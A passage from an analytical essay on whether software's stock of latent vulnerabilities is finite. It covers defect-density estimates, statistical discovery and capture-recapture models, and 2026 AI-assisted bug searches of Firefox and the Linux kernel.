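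Studies of ordinary defects also show that large modules have fewer defects per line than small ones. In a 2008 study of Mozilla and three other products, quoted by Bugayenko, Güneş Koru and colleagues found that defects increased more slowly than module size. Multiplying lines by a constant defect density could therefore overestimate the number of defects in large modules.

### Is the density uniform?

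The commercial web applications suggest that density isn't constant, even within one company. The static analyser reported one issue per 257 lines in one part of the code and one per 2,825 lines in another, an elevenfold difference, although the teams were similar. The Tomcat study shows that this variation can make predictions inaccurate. Its model predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per KLOC, or about one in Tomcat's 151,509 lines of Java, but the records showed 0.07, or about eleven. The study suggests that density may depend strongly on a system's size, its type or both.

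The number of defects per line also depends on the programming language. The 2015 review cites a comparison by Geoffrey Phipps in which C++ programs had two to three times as many defects per line as Java programs. Some languages prevent most memory errors. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos add that the kind of application and the developers' habits influence which flaws a program contains. An average for all software may therefore be fairly stable but still badly wrong for any one program.

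### Can an attacker reach all the code?

Alhazmi and colleagues found about three times as many known vulnerabilities per line of code in Windows NT 4.0, a server system, as in Windows 95 and 98, which ran on personal computers. They suggest this is because more of NT's code handled outside access, and probably also because people tested NT more thoroughly. In Windows 2000, Microsoft added a lot of code that had little to do with outside access, and the number of known vulnerabilities per line fell by more than half.

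The Linux kernel's source includes drivers for many kinds of hardware. A flaw in a driver for a network card may be serious for someone who owns that card, but it doesn't help an attacker against a computer that never loads the driver. An estimate for all 30 million lines of the kernel therefore exceeds the number of flaws in the code that any one machine runs, even if the flaw densities are right.

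### Do known vulnerabilities show how many are left?

Alhazmi and colleagues distinguish the known vulnerability density from the residual density, which covers vulnerabilities that nobody has found. The latent stock depends on the residual density, which no published count measures. Windows XP had 88 known vulnerabilities in January 2005 and, according to Colorado State University (2006), 173 by June 2006. The known density nearly doubled in seventeen months, with no comparable growth in the code.

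A curve fitted to past discoveries may not give a reliable estimate of the total. Alhazmi and colleagues assumed that discoveries speed up as a product becomes popular and then level off at a finite total. Their fit for Windows XP put that total at 88, the number already known, even though they expected more. The curve passed their statistical test, but the test only measured how well it matched the data so far.

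Vulnerability counts also depend on who reports them. From 2010 to 2020, the catalogue listed 153 CVEs for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Yet Blessing and colleagues found that 44 of the 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities they checked also affected LibreSSL, and 35 affected BoringSSL. A low defect density may mean either a good product or a bad inspection, according to a 1988 software standard from the engineering body IEEE that Bugayenko quotes.

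For these reasons, Blessing and colleagues call their figure of about one CVE per KLOC a lower bound and say that the true figure is very likely higher, though nobody can know by how much.

### Flaws that arise between components

Estimates from lines of code may miss vulnerabilities that don't belong to any particular line. Lawfare raises the possibility that some bugs emerge from subtle interactions within a system. If we divide a 30-million-line kernel into 30,000 blocks of 1,000 lines, there are 30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2, or about 450 million, pairs of blocks that could interact. That number is large, but it doesn't imply that the supply of flaws is unlimited.

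Such flaws do exist, and they typically arise when two programmers make different assumptions about the data passed between their parts of the program. Suppose one programmer makes the browser reject captions of more than 255 characters, and another copies the accepted captions into a space of 256 bytes. This works for plain English, where each character takes one byte. But an emoji usually takes four, so a caption of 255 emoji needs 1,020 bytes and overflows the space. The check and the copy each do what their author intended, and the vulnerability comes from confusing characters with bytes.

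The number of possible pairs is still almost useless for estimating the number of these flaws, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of block size. The same kernel has about 45 billion pairs with blocks of 100 lines and about 4.5 million with blocks of 10,000 lines, but the number of flaws is the same in both cases.

Most pairs also have nothing to do with each other. A printer driver and a microphone driver, for example, exchange no data. To estimate the number of flaws from the number of pairs, we would need to know how likely a pair is to contain a flaw. If the chance is one in a thousand, there are 450,000 flaws, and if it is one in a hundred million, there are four or five. Geer's USENIX column makes a similar point about intelligent life. If it requires six independent conditions that each have a 1% chance, the expected number of inhabited planets is below one, even in a galaxy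 of 100 billion stars.

One fix can also repair several faulty pairs. If 500 parts of the browser pass captions to the routine that confuses characters with bytes, correcting that routine fixes all 500 pairs, so they count as one vulnerability.

The copies of OpenSSL allow a rough test of whether vulnerabilities increase in proportion to the number of pairs. BoringSSL kept 30% of the code and therefore only 9% of the pairs, so it should have retained about five of the 59 vulnerabilities, but it retained 35. LibreSSL kept 78% of the code and therefore 61% of the pairs, which predicts 36 vulnerabilities. It retained 44, close to the 46 expected if vulnerabilities are proportional to the amount of code. The test is imperfect because the developers removed whole features, such as obsolete encryption methods, that may have had few connections to the rest of the code. Even so, the results don't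 support the idea that vulnerabilities increase as fast as pairs do.

An estimate based on vulnerability density should not include a large extra allowance for vulnerabilities that arise from interactions between components. Researchers calculate density from a program's reported vulnerabilities, which already include the interaction vulnerabilities people have found.

### Arguments from size in 2026

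The largest numbers published in 2026 come from Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos and don't describe ordinary software. Besides the limit of 10.7 billion flaws for the Vulnerability Factory, they give what they call a naive estimate of how many different programs of that kind could exist. They count every possible combination of 1,447 catalogued types of weakness and get 2¹⁴⁴⁷, a number with 436 digits. As with the pairs of blocks, this counts possibilities and doesn't measure how many flaws programmers have left in a browser or a kernel.

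Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* argues from size more loosely, saying that the recent surge in reports should be no surprise because the kernel has more than 40 million lines. Two thousand vulnerabilities in 40 million lines is 0.05 per KLOC, half of Veracode's figure. A surge of that size is therefore compatible with the old densities, but it is equally compatible with 4,000 or 400,000 vulnerabilities remaining in the kernel.

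HackerOne's point about earlier searchers is a fair criticism of densities based on known vulnerabilities, and the doubling of XP's count supports it. But a searcher who finds ten times as many vulnerabilities as before may have found a tenth of those that exist or nearly all of them.

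## How ability and effort determine what is found and what stays hidden

When a search finds nothing, either the program has no flaws or the searcher can't find them. To tell which, we need to know how the number of discoveries depends on the searcher's ability and search time. In a simple model, discoveries can rise steeply as searchers improve, even though the number of flaws stays fixed.

### The discovery model

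Suppose a searcher examines a program in separate runs. A run could be an hour of fuzzing, or one session in which an AI model reads the code. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that one run finds vulnerability *i*. The run misses it with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, so *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up the chances of finding each vulnerability at least once gives the number that *n* runs should find on average:

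*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ].

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used this formula to study how fuzzers scale. They took it from Böhme's earlier work on software testing as species discovery, in which each bug is like a species and each test is like an animal caught in a biologist's net. Effort is the number *n*, and capability is the whole list of probabilities, since a searcher may be good at finding one kind of flaw and very bad at finding another.

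A hypothetical program has 11,100 vulnerabilities. A run has a 1 in 10 chance of finding each of 100 easy ones, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding each of 1,000 medium ones, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding each of 10,000 hard ones. Nobody adds or fixes any vulnerabilities during the search. The table gives the average number of discoveries in each group.

| Runs | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
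| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 10 | 65 | 10 | 1 | 76 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 10 | 205 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 632 | 100 | 832 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 952 | 2,052 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 6,321 | 7,421 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,100 |

A hundred runs find all the easy flaws but less than 2% of the total. Increasing the number of runs to 1,000 adds 627 discoveries, going to 10,000 adds another 1,220, and going to 100,000 adds another 5,369. A million runs would find practically everything, but someone who had seen the results only up to 100,000 might well conclude that the supply has no end.

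The searcher finds little of each group until the number of runs approaches 1/*p*. After 1/*p* runs, the searcher has found about 63% of the group, and after ten times as many, nearly all of it.

### More effort and more ability

Suppose a better searcher is ten times as likely to find each medium and hard flaw on each run. In a hundred runs, it finds about 833 flaws from the same fixed stock of 11,100, compared with 205 for the old searcher. The old searcher would have found 832 in a thousand runs. For flaws that are hard to find, a tenfold increase in the chance of finding them on each run has almost the same effect as ten times as many runs.

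A more able searcher finds easy flaws sooner and also finds harder flaws that a less able one would probably miss. Only the second effect makes the list of discoveries longer. If the chance of finding an easy flaw in one run rises from 10% to 100%, the searcher finds it in the first run instead of around the tenth, but a search of 100 runs would almost certainly have found it anyway. For a given medium flaw, the chance of discovery over 100 runs rises from about 10% to 63%.

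This complicates the test that MTS described, in which developers harden their code with one generation of models and then search it with the next. If the developers of the invented program fix the first 205 flaws and then run the better searcher 100 times, it finds about 673 more. That is over three times the first number, even though no new flaws were added. A large second batch shows that the first searcher missed a lot, but it doesn't show that the supply is inexhaustible. A small second batch would be more informative, provided that the second searcher is much better.

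Sometimes more effort is a poor substitute for ability. Suppose each file in the photograph format ends with a four-byte checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the file, and the browser discards any file whose checksum is wrong. A fuzzer that fills in these bytes at random gets them right once in about 4.3 billion attempts, which takes about 50 days on average at 1,000 attempts a second. A searcher that reads the code can see how the browser calculates the checksum and get it right every time.

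If *p*ᵢ is exactly zero, no amount of effort will find the flaw. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, gives the example of a medical database that should show patients' records only to doctors with US citizenship but also shows them to nurse practitioners. If the rule isn't written down in the program, a searcher that sees only the code can't know that anything is wrong. A person has to supply the rule, however skilled the searcher is at reading code.

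### Why software gets reliable so slowly

Records of ordinary failures give some idea of how hard the flaws in real programs are to find. The chance that a single bug survives *t* random tests falls exponentially, as *e*^(−*Et*), where *E* is the chance that one test triggers it. If all of a program's bugs were equally easy to trigger, its failures would soon become very rare. But when Adams examined the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, he found that the chance of the next test failing fell only as *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant, so ten times as much testing made failures only ten times rarer.

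Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained this in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* by adding up the failures caused by many bugs of very different difficulty. After 1,000 tests, developers have probably removed the bugs that show up in one test in ten. Bugs that show up in one test in a million are still there but rarely cause a failure. Most failures therefore come from bugs that show up in roughly one test in 1,000. After 10,000 tests, most failures come from bugs that show up in about one test in 10,000. If there are about as many bugs at each level of difficulty, the failure rate is a constant number of bugs divided by the number of tests.

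The number of bugs left is therefore roughly *N*₀ − *k* log *t*, where *N*₀ is the number at the start. If going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 removes 100 bugs, removing the next 100 takes 90,000 more tests, and the 100 after that take 900,000. Statisticians call a distribution like this long-tailed, because a few items are common and many are rare.

The formula depends on how many bugs there are at each level of difficulty. Brady and colleagues report that, in Adams's figures, the bugs that tests rarely trigger are spread roughly equally across the levels. Among the easier bugs, the number at each level rises about tenfold for each hundredfold fall in the chance of triggering them. The invented program has this steeper pattern throughout, so its discoveries accelerate instead of rising by equal steps.

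They also found that a tester's results depend mostly on the tests. In their experience of commercial software, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then slows down, but a new tester who takes over often finds several important bugs quickly. The new tester concentrates on different features, so flaws that were nearly impossible for the first team to find may be easy to find now. A team that has reached diminishing returns therefore knows little about how many flaws someone else would find.

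### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

All of this concerns ordinary bugs, which users run into by accident. Ross Anderson applied it to attackers, who look for flaws on purpose. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he argued that the same mathematics holds for any kind of bug, including those that breach a security policy, as long as there are enough of them and the definition is consistent.

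He asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose that withholding the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If only attackers face this difficulty, their chance of success in each test falls by a factor of λ. But if defenders also had to test without the code, their testing was only 1/λ as effective, and they left more flaws behind. The two effects cancel, and attackers succeed as often as before. Likewise, if everyone gets a better tool, attackers find each flaw more easily, but defenders have left fewer flaws to find, and the effects again cancel.

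The cancellation depends on equal numbers of flaws at each level of difficulty. In the invented program, if defenders run the original searcher 100 times and fix the 205 flaws it finds, an attacker who then runs it 100 times finds about 96 more. If both sides have the better searcher, the defenders fix 833 flaws, but the attacker still finds about 331. The defenders are worse off because the better searcher brings a larger group of flaws within range of both sides. If only the defenders have the better searcher and the attacker uses the old one, the attacker finds about 45. In this example, an early lead helps defenders a lot, at least if they use the time to fix what they find.

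Anderson also describes an extreme case in which attackers have a large advantage. A system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the attacker's is only about 0.1%. Fixing bugs one at a time is then nearly useless, as Schneier argued for plentiful vulnerabilities. This conclusion depends on all the bugs being equally hard to find. In the invented program, two searchers who each make 100 runs both find all the easy flaws, so fixing those does stop an attacker from using them.

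### The cost of finding one more flaw

Böhme and Falk measured how quickly returns diminish for fuzzers. They used more than four years of computer time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs with two popular tools, LibFuzzer and AFL. In the largest test, LibFuzzer ran four six-hour searches on each of 263 programs, which had 58.3 million lines of code in total. Another test used 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, and repeated the search 20 times. AFL ran for 96 hours on each of five further programs and for 90 days on a sixth, libxml2.

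"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" concluded that adding machines greatly speeds up finding the same bugs but does much less to find new ones. With 512 machines instead of one, LibFuzzer would need less than a minute to find what had taken it nearly six hours. But finding each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. In the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the number of extra discoveries rose in a nearly straight line with each doubling of machines, and that line accounted for at least 97% of the variation.

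Böhme and Falk estimated the times for 512 machines by dividing the times recorded on single machines by 512, rather than by running that many. They directly observed how discoveries slow down over time, but they assumed that twice as many machines generate twice as many inputs and share all their findings without any delay. This assumption makes large searches look faster than they would be, since real machines take time to communicate. The evidence on vulnerabilities is also thinner than the evidence on code coverage (how much of a program's code the fuzzer has exercised), because it comes from a small set of known flaws.

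To explain the result, they simulated up to 1,000 bugs, spread evenly over 32 levels of difficulty, with bugs at each level half as likely to be found as those at the level before. With 1,000 bugs, each level has about 31, so each doubling of effort finds about 31 more. This is essentially the distribution that Brady and colleagues had derived for failures in use. If all bugs were equally hard to find, effort would not have to grow exponentially, and a moderate increase would find nearly all of them at once.

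Böhme and Falk illustrate the need for more machines with an example about Google, which was fuzzing its software on 25,000. Suppose it stops finding bugs, switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical ones. An attacker would then need 250 million machines to find five more. Böhme and Falk also say that an attacker with 5 million machines would have at most a 15% chance of finding even one, which seems too low. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling. An attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would therefore have about an even chance of finding one.

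Individual programs were less regular than the average. For the network tool Wireshark, eight machines and 64 machines reached the same coverage in 45 minutes. For libxml2, coverage grew slowly and then suddenly sped up, and the 90-day search showed two phases of steady growth. A search that has nearly stalled can therefore speed up again if it gets past some obstacle, even with the same tool.

### Does the exponential cost apply to AI models?

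Böhme and Falk did not include AI models that reason about code in their experiments, and they invited others to test their findings on other tools. The formula has no term specific to fuzzing. If someone runs the same model repeatedly on the same code with the same instructions, some flaws will turn up in nearly every run and others in very few, so later runs will mostly repeat what earlier ones found. The number of runs needed to find each new flaw will probably rise steeply here too, although how steeply depends on how the flaws vary in difficulty for that model.

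Switching to a better model is different from adding machines. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann replied that the difficulty of finding a bug isn't fixed, because a better method can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that guesses the checksum's four bytes would need 32 doublings of effort to match a searcher that can calculate them. A law about the number of machines can't predict the effect of such a searcher.

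Even with a better model, the effort needed to find more flaws may still grow exponentially. A model that is ten times as likely to find every hard flaw does about as well as the old model would with ten times as many runs. In a program with equal numbers of flaws at each level of difficulty, this adds as many discoveries as the previous tenfold increase in effort did. The better model improves on adding runs only if it makes some flaws vastly easier to find or costs much less than the extra runs.

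An AI search can also be systematic rather than random. Böhme and Falk contrast the fuzzers they studied with deterministic ones, which work through a finite list of possibilities and then stop. A harness can assign one run to each file, record what earlier runs found and tell later runs to look elsewhere. This reduces duplicated effort, but it doesn't help with a flaw that the model fails to recognise even when it examines the right code. Sharing information made a large difference to fuzzers in a small experiment, where 32 that didn't share useful inputs scaled little better than 32 that learned nothing from their results.

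The law therefore predicts reasonably well what one model will find if its owner keeps running it, but it is a poor guide to what the next model will find.

### Estimating what is left from two searches

Geer proposed adapting methods used to count frogs. They compare the results of two searches to try to estimate the total number of flaws without knowing how likely each one is to be found. In his examples, two teams found six flaws in common, which gave a capture-recapture estimate of about 424 flaws, and a second search found 27% fewer flaws than the first, which gave a removal estimate of about 290.

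Both methods fail badly on the invented program. If two teams each run the original searcher 100 times, each team will find about 205 flaws, with about 109 in common. Capture-recapture estimates the total at 205² ÷ 109, or about 386, when the true number is 11,100. Nearly all the overlap comes from easy flaws, which makes both teams look far more thorough than they are.

The removal method also gives 386. The second search finds 96 flaws after developers have fixed the first 205, so the estimate is 205² ÷ (205 − 96). This is the same calculation as before, because the flaws that both teams would find are exactly the ones that the second team can no longer find once they are fixed. If the two searches are equally capable, the methods use the same information, so their agreement is not further evidence that the estimate is right.

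Geer describes a remedy from a 1993 study by Vander Wiel and Votta, who simulated design reviews at Bell Labs. They suggested sorting flaws into groups that are about equally easy to find and estimating each group separately. This works well for the medium flaws in the invented program. Each team finds about 95 of them, with nine in common, which gives the correct total of about 1,000. For the hard flaws, each team finds about ten and the average overlap is 0.01, so in 99 cases out of 100 the teams have none in common and the formula requires dividing by zero. Vander Wiel and Votta warned that the method needs some overlap in every group. In practice, we would also need to know how hard each flaw is to find before sorting them.

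Geer recommended starting with three or more independent teams attacking the same software. He knew of nobody who had used these methods to estimate undiscovered vulnerabilities.

### Flaws that turn up only once

Species statistics work with a single search, as long as it consists of many runs. If most discoveries have turned up many times, the searcher has probably seen most of what it can find. If many have turned up only once, it probably has more to find.

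In the invented program, 100 runs find about 101 flaws exactly once and 4.7 twice. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method that predicts how many new flaws the next run will find by dividing the number of flaws found exactly once by the number of runs. This gives 101 ÷ 100, or about one new flaw, which is almost exactly right. The searcher's owner can therefore judge quite well whether another run is worth the money.

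Estimating the total is much harder. A standard method due to the statistician Anne Chao uses the number found once, *f*₁, and the number found twice, *f*₂:

total = number found + [(*n* − 1) / *n*] × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

For the invented program, this gives an estimate of about 1,280 flaws, but the true total is nearly nine times as large. The estimate is not far above 1,100, the number of easy and medium flaws, because the search has found only ten of the hard ones. Almost all of those ten have turned up only once, so they look just like medium flaws found once, and the results contain almost no sign of the other 9,990.

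The estimate rises to about 1,420 with 100 runs of the better searcher, and to about 10,700, close to the true number, with 10,000 runs of the original one. The software is the same in each case, so only the search explains the changes. The estimate covers what a given searcher can reach with roughly the effort spent, which is why statisticians treat Chao's figure as a minimum. If a company uses such a method to report that its model has found 90% of the flaws, it's safer to assume that the percentage covers only flaws the model is good at finding.

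Saxe makes the same point by recalling security researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the angler may need a net instead of a pole.

### Duplicates and dependence

Spring rejects these statistics for fuzzing altogether because it isn't obvious when two crashes come from the same vulnerability. The methods also assume that the catches are independent, which he says isn't true of program outputs.

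Miscounting duplicates can change the estimate a lot. If Geer's two teams fail to match two of the six flaws they both found, the overlap falls to four and the estimate rises from 424 to about 636. Treating every crash as a separate flaw would inflate the estimate even more, because most flaws would appear to have been found only once.

However, people can sort crashes by cause. According to Shape of Code (2023), researchers ran eight fuzzers on the program JasPer more than 15,000 times in all and traced the crashes to 77 distinct coding mistakes. Spring replies that deciding whether two crashes need the same fix still leaves the problem of deciding what counts as one fix. That is true, but a team that applies one rule consistently can still compare its own searches.

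Dependence is more serious, and it usually pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. If two teams use similar tools, they find and miss the same flaws, so the overlap is large and the stock looks smaller than it is. Two AI models with similar training could also miss the same flaws. Teams can also divide up the code, which reduces the overlap and makes the stock look too large. Since both kinds of dependence are plausible, it's hard to say how wrong an estimate is without knowing how the searchers worked.

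Spring thinks that fuzzing a program for 300 hours and finding nothing provides little or no evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain. He is right about the total, but the result is evidence about how quickly the same fuzzer would find the next one. If it were still finding flaws at an average rate of one per 100 hours, it would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 300. We can therefore be fairly confident that it would need more than 100 hours, on average, to find the next one. An attacker with the same fuzzer would face the same wait, but one with a different tool might find a flaw sooner.

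### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery is a real-world version of capture-recapture. If independent searchers often report the same vulnerability, fixing it probably deprives attackers of a vulnerability they could have used. Rescorla argued in 2004 that rediscovery is too rare to matter because the pool of vulnerabilities is so large.

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), used Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 to measure how often people independently found the same vulnerability. Microsoft credited outside reporters for 182 vulnerabilities. Ozment looked for those with more than one reporter, then used public reports and emails to check whether the reporters had worked independently. He confirmed that they had for 14 of the 182 vulnerabilities, or 7.7%, including two with three independent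 reporters. In one case, the reports arrived nine days apart.

This is probably an underestimate. The records include only rediscoveries made before Microsoft released the patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every later reporter. On the other hand, Microsoft may have combined two slightly different flaws into one entry. Ozment acknowledges that the data aren't precise enough for a rigorous analysis, but they show that rediscovery is too common to ignore.

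He also suggests why rediscovery happens. People use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a product that handles security, and all start looking for a new kind of flaw when somebody publicises it. Between August and October 2004, for example, people published 22 vulnerabilities in graphics libraries. These searches are far from independent, so a high rate of rediscovery may mean that few flaws are left, or just that everyone is looking in the same place.

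A rediscovery rate also depends on effort. If two searchers each make one run on the invented program, the second finds about 9% of what the first finds. If they each make 100 runs, the second finds about 53%. The program contains the same vulnerabilities in both cases, so we can't infer from Ozment's 7.7% how many vulnerabilities Microsoft's products contained.

The research organisation RAND studied the overlap between vulnerabilities that people disclose and those they keep secret. In a 2017 USENIX column, Geer and Jon Callas quote its conclusion that the overlap appears to be relatively small, which implies that vulnerabilities "may either be dense or very hard to find". Some experts immediately dismissed parts of RAND's report as simplistic. Geer and Callas add another explanation, which Errata Security had also given, that vulnerabilities are sparse but there is too much new code to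 search.

The discovery model suggests another reason for caution in interpreting secret collections. Suppose that an attacker and a public research team each search the invented program 100 times. The public team reports what it finds and developers fix those flaws, which leaves the attacker with 96 of the original 205, none of them easy to find. If another public team then makes 100 runs, it finds about 9% of the attacker's remaining collection, compared with 53% of the original one. Because disclosure keeps removing the flaws that other people can find, secret collections will tend to have little overlap with public discoveries, even if public searchers have already found and fixed everything that is easy.

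## What AI models of increasing capability have found

In early 2026, two Claude models searched the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. The first model's search led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and the second, more capable model's search led to 271 in Firefox 150. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites this more than tenfold rise as evidence of the newer model's performance. But the harness and the people running the search also changed, so we can't tell from the two totals how much of the rise came from the newer model.

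### Two searches of Firefox

Anthropic's researchers ran the first search over two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. They began with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Claude reported a vulnerability there after twenty minutes, and by the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla then asked them to send everything without checking each report first. They scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent the 112 reports that yielded the 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

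After fixing these flaws, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. The harness ran many virtual machines in parallel and had the model on each one search a particular file for bugs. The model could write and run a test case to check whether a suspected bug was real, and other parts of the system removed duplicates. Mozilla first used this harness with Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox, and found an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities. It then switched to Mythos Preview.

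Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The high-severity share was 66%, compared with 64% in the first search, so the larger total doesn't come from counting more trivial flaws. Both totals count bugs that Mozilla accepted and fixed, so false alarms don't explain the increase either. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told an interviewer that the harness produced "almost no false positives", according to TechRadar. Mozilla's experiments with older models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false positives to be practical.

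Mozilla had already fuzzed Firefox for years, outside researchers had studied it, and most of the fixes from the Opus 4.6 search were in place. Some of the bugs Mozilla found with AI were 15 or 20 years old. One bug, which fuzzers had missed for years, let a web page overflow a 16-bit number used in Firefox's layout by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table.

The sequence therefore resembles MTS's test of searching hardened code with the next model. The first search missed a great deal, but the sequence can't show how much Opus 4.6 would have found with Mozilla's harness and more time. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques. The published accounts don't give a search budget for either total. The one figure Ben Asher and colleagues mention, about $4,000, was spent on a separate test of whether Claude could write exploits.

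Mozilla's figures for April allow a slightly better comparison. Of the 423 security bugs it fixed that month, 271 were the ones announced for Firefox 150 and 41 came from outside reports. The other 111 were split roughly equally among bugs found with Mythos and fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models in the same pipeline, and bugs found with other techniques such as fuzzing. The pipeline therefore found about 308 of the bugs with Mythos and about 37 with other models, a ratio of about eight to one. But Mozilla may have run Mythos more often, and it had already fixed some of the bugs found with other models in earlier months.

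The number of fixes also depends on how many people can make them. Mozilla brought in several engineering teams for the Opus 4.6 reports and handled them like a security incident, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). More than 100 people contributed code to the later effort. A developer with a smaller staff could have had the same search results but made far fewer fixes that month.

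### Firefox after April

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. In May, it wrote that it had not yet found all of the browser's latent bugs.

The later figures don't settle this. At the end of September, Antipov (2026) reported in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* that Mozilla had counted 76 vulnerabilities in Firefox and called almost half of them critical. Seventy-six is about a quarter of the 316 internally reported bugs Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, but Mozilla has since changed how it lists such bugs.

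Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each internally found memory bug. Under this rule, the 316 bugs in Firefox 150 would have had 316 entries instead of three. If the 76 entries follow the old rule, some of them may cover many bugs. Firefox has also had a faster release cycle since September, so fixes have less time to accumulate between releases. Braun and Kerschbaumer write that many recent releases have included more security fixes, but they give no totals and warn that CVE counts alone do not reliably measure security.

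Either way, 76 is well above the monthly numbers for 2025, so Mozilla was probably still fixing bugs faster in the autumn than before it adopted these models. We can't tell whether the pace was higher or lower than in April.

The first twenty vulnerabilities listed in Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), published on 13 October, are all high severity. Mozilla's own staff reported nine, Amy Burnett of OpenAI six, and other people five. Five of Burnett's six are in the code that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly, another language for web programs. Anthropic's researchers had started their search of Firefox with the JavaScript engine eight months earlier, so serious flaws remained in a part of the browser that several groups had searched.

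The advisory lists who found the flaws but not which tools they used, and Mozilla may have written some of the flawed code after the earlier searches. The continued finds in the JavaScript engine could therefore come from better models reaching harder flaws, the same models still working through a large stock of flaws, or new code bringing new ones.

### The Linux kernel and the effect of the harness

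At Black Hat USA 2026, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described searches of the Linux kernel that he had carried out with undergraduates. According to WeLiveSecurity, the team's benchmark was the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that Mythos had discovered, as reported in a June *Washington Post* article. The team had found about 300 with earlier GPT models from OpenAI.

The team attributed Mythos's lead of about 60% in finding kernel vulnerabilities to the workflows used with it, rather than to the model itself. A workflow is the sequence of steps that a harness takes a model through. The team built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600 vulnerabilities. It then trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and found about 1,000.

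The total more than tripled without a new generation of models. The workflows accounted for the first doubling, and extra training accounted for the rest. That training did make the models more capable, but a university team could do it itself. A count of 479 or 1,000 therefore depends on the model, training, workflow and search effort together, and changing any of these can change how the models rank.

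We should be careful with these figures, because the 479 reached the audience through a newspaper and the other totals are rounded numbers from a talk. WeLiveSecurity's account omits severities, costs, false-positive rates and whether the team searched the same kernel version each time. Shoshitaishvili's team also found flaws faster than it could write them up with proposed fixes. If the 479 were confirmed vulnerabilities and the 1,000 included many unchecked ones, the real gap between the two searches would be smaller.

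According to *SoK*, a review of AI vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), an automated fuzzing service called syzbot had already reported 8,387 bugs in the kernel between 2019 and 2023. As in Firefox, the newer searches evidently found flaws that years of fuzzing had missed.

The most useful missing figure is how many of the 479 vulnerabilities were also among the 1,000. The simple capture-recapture formula would give a total of 1,000 vulnerabilities if all 479 were, and about 10,000 if only 48 were. Both estimates would be rough, but a small overlap would be strong evidence that neither search had come close to finding everything.

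The kernel results are also a rough guide to interpreting the Firefox results. If Mozilla's harness doubled what Opus 4.6 could find, as the workflows did for the GPT models, the better model, the choice of files and the amount of searching would together account for the remaining sixfold rise. The harness's true effect could easily be smaller or larger than twofold, since a browser and a kernel pose different problems. Even so, I would be surprised if the model contributed nothing, and twelvefold is probably too high an estimate of its contribution.

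### Project Glasswing's totals

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to the makers of important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities itself. The totals on its public dashboard of the open-source results (Anthropic, 2026) grew considerably between May and November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
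| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The first row is the largest and the least informative. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone had checked it. We can't assume that the 94.2% confirmation rate holds for all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and real bugs that developers are unlikely to fix, for example because they are in code that an attacker can't normally reach.

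The November figure for reports to developers was lower than October's because Anthropic discovered that many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. The CVE catalogue can also count a flaw twice, and at least four findings on the dashboard have two CVEs each.

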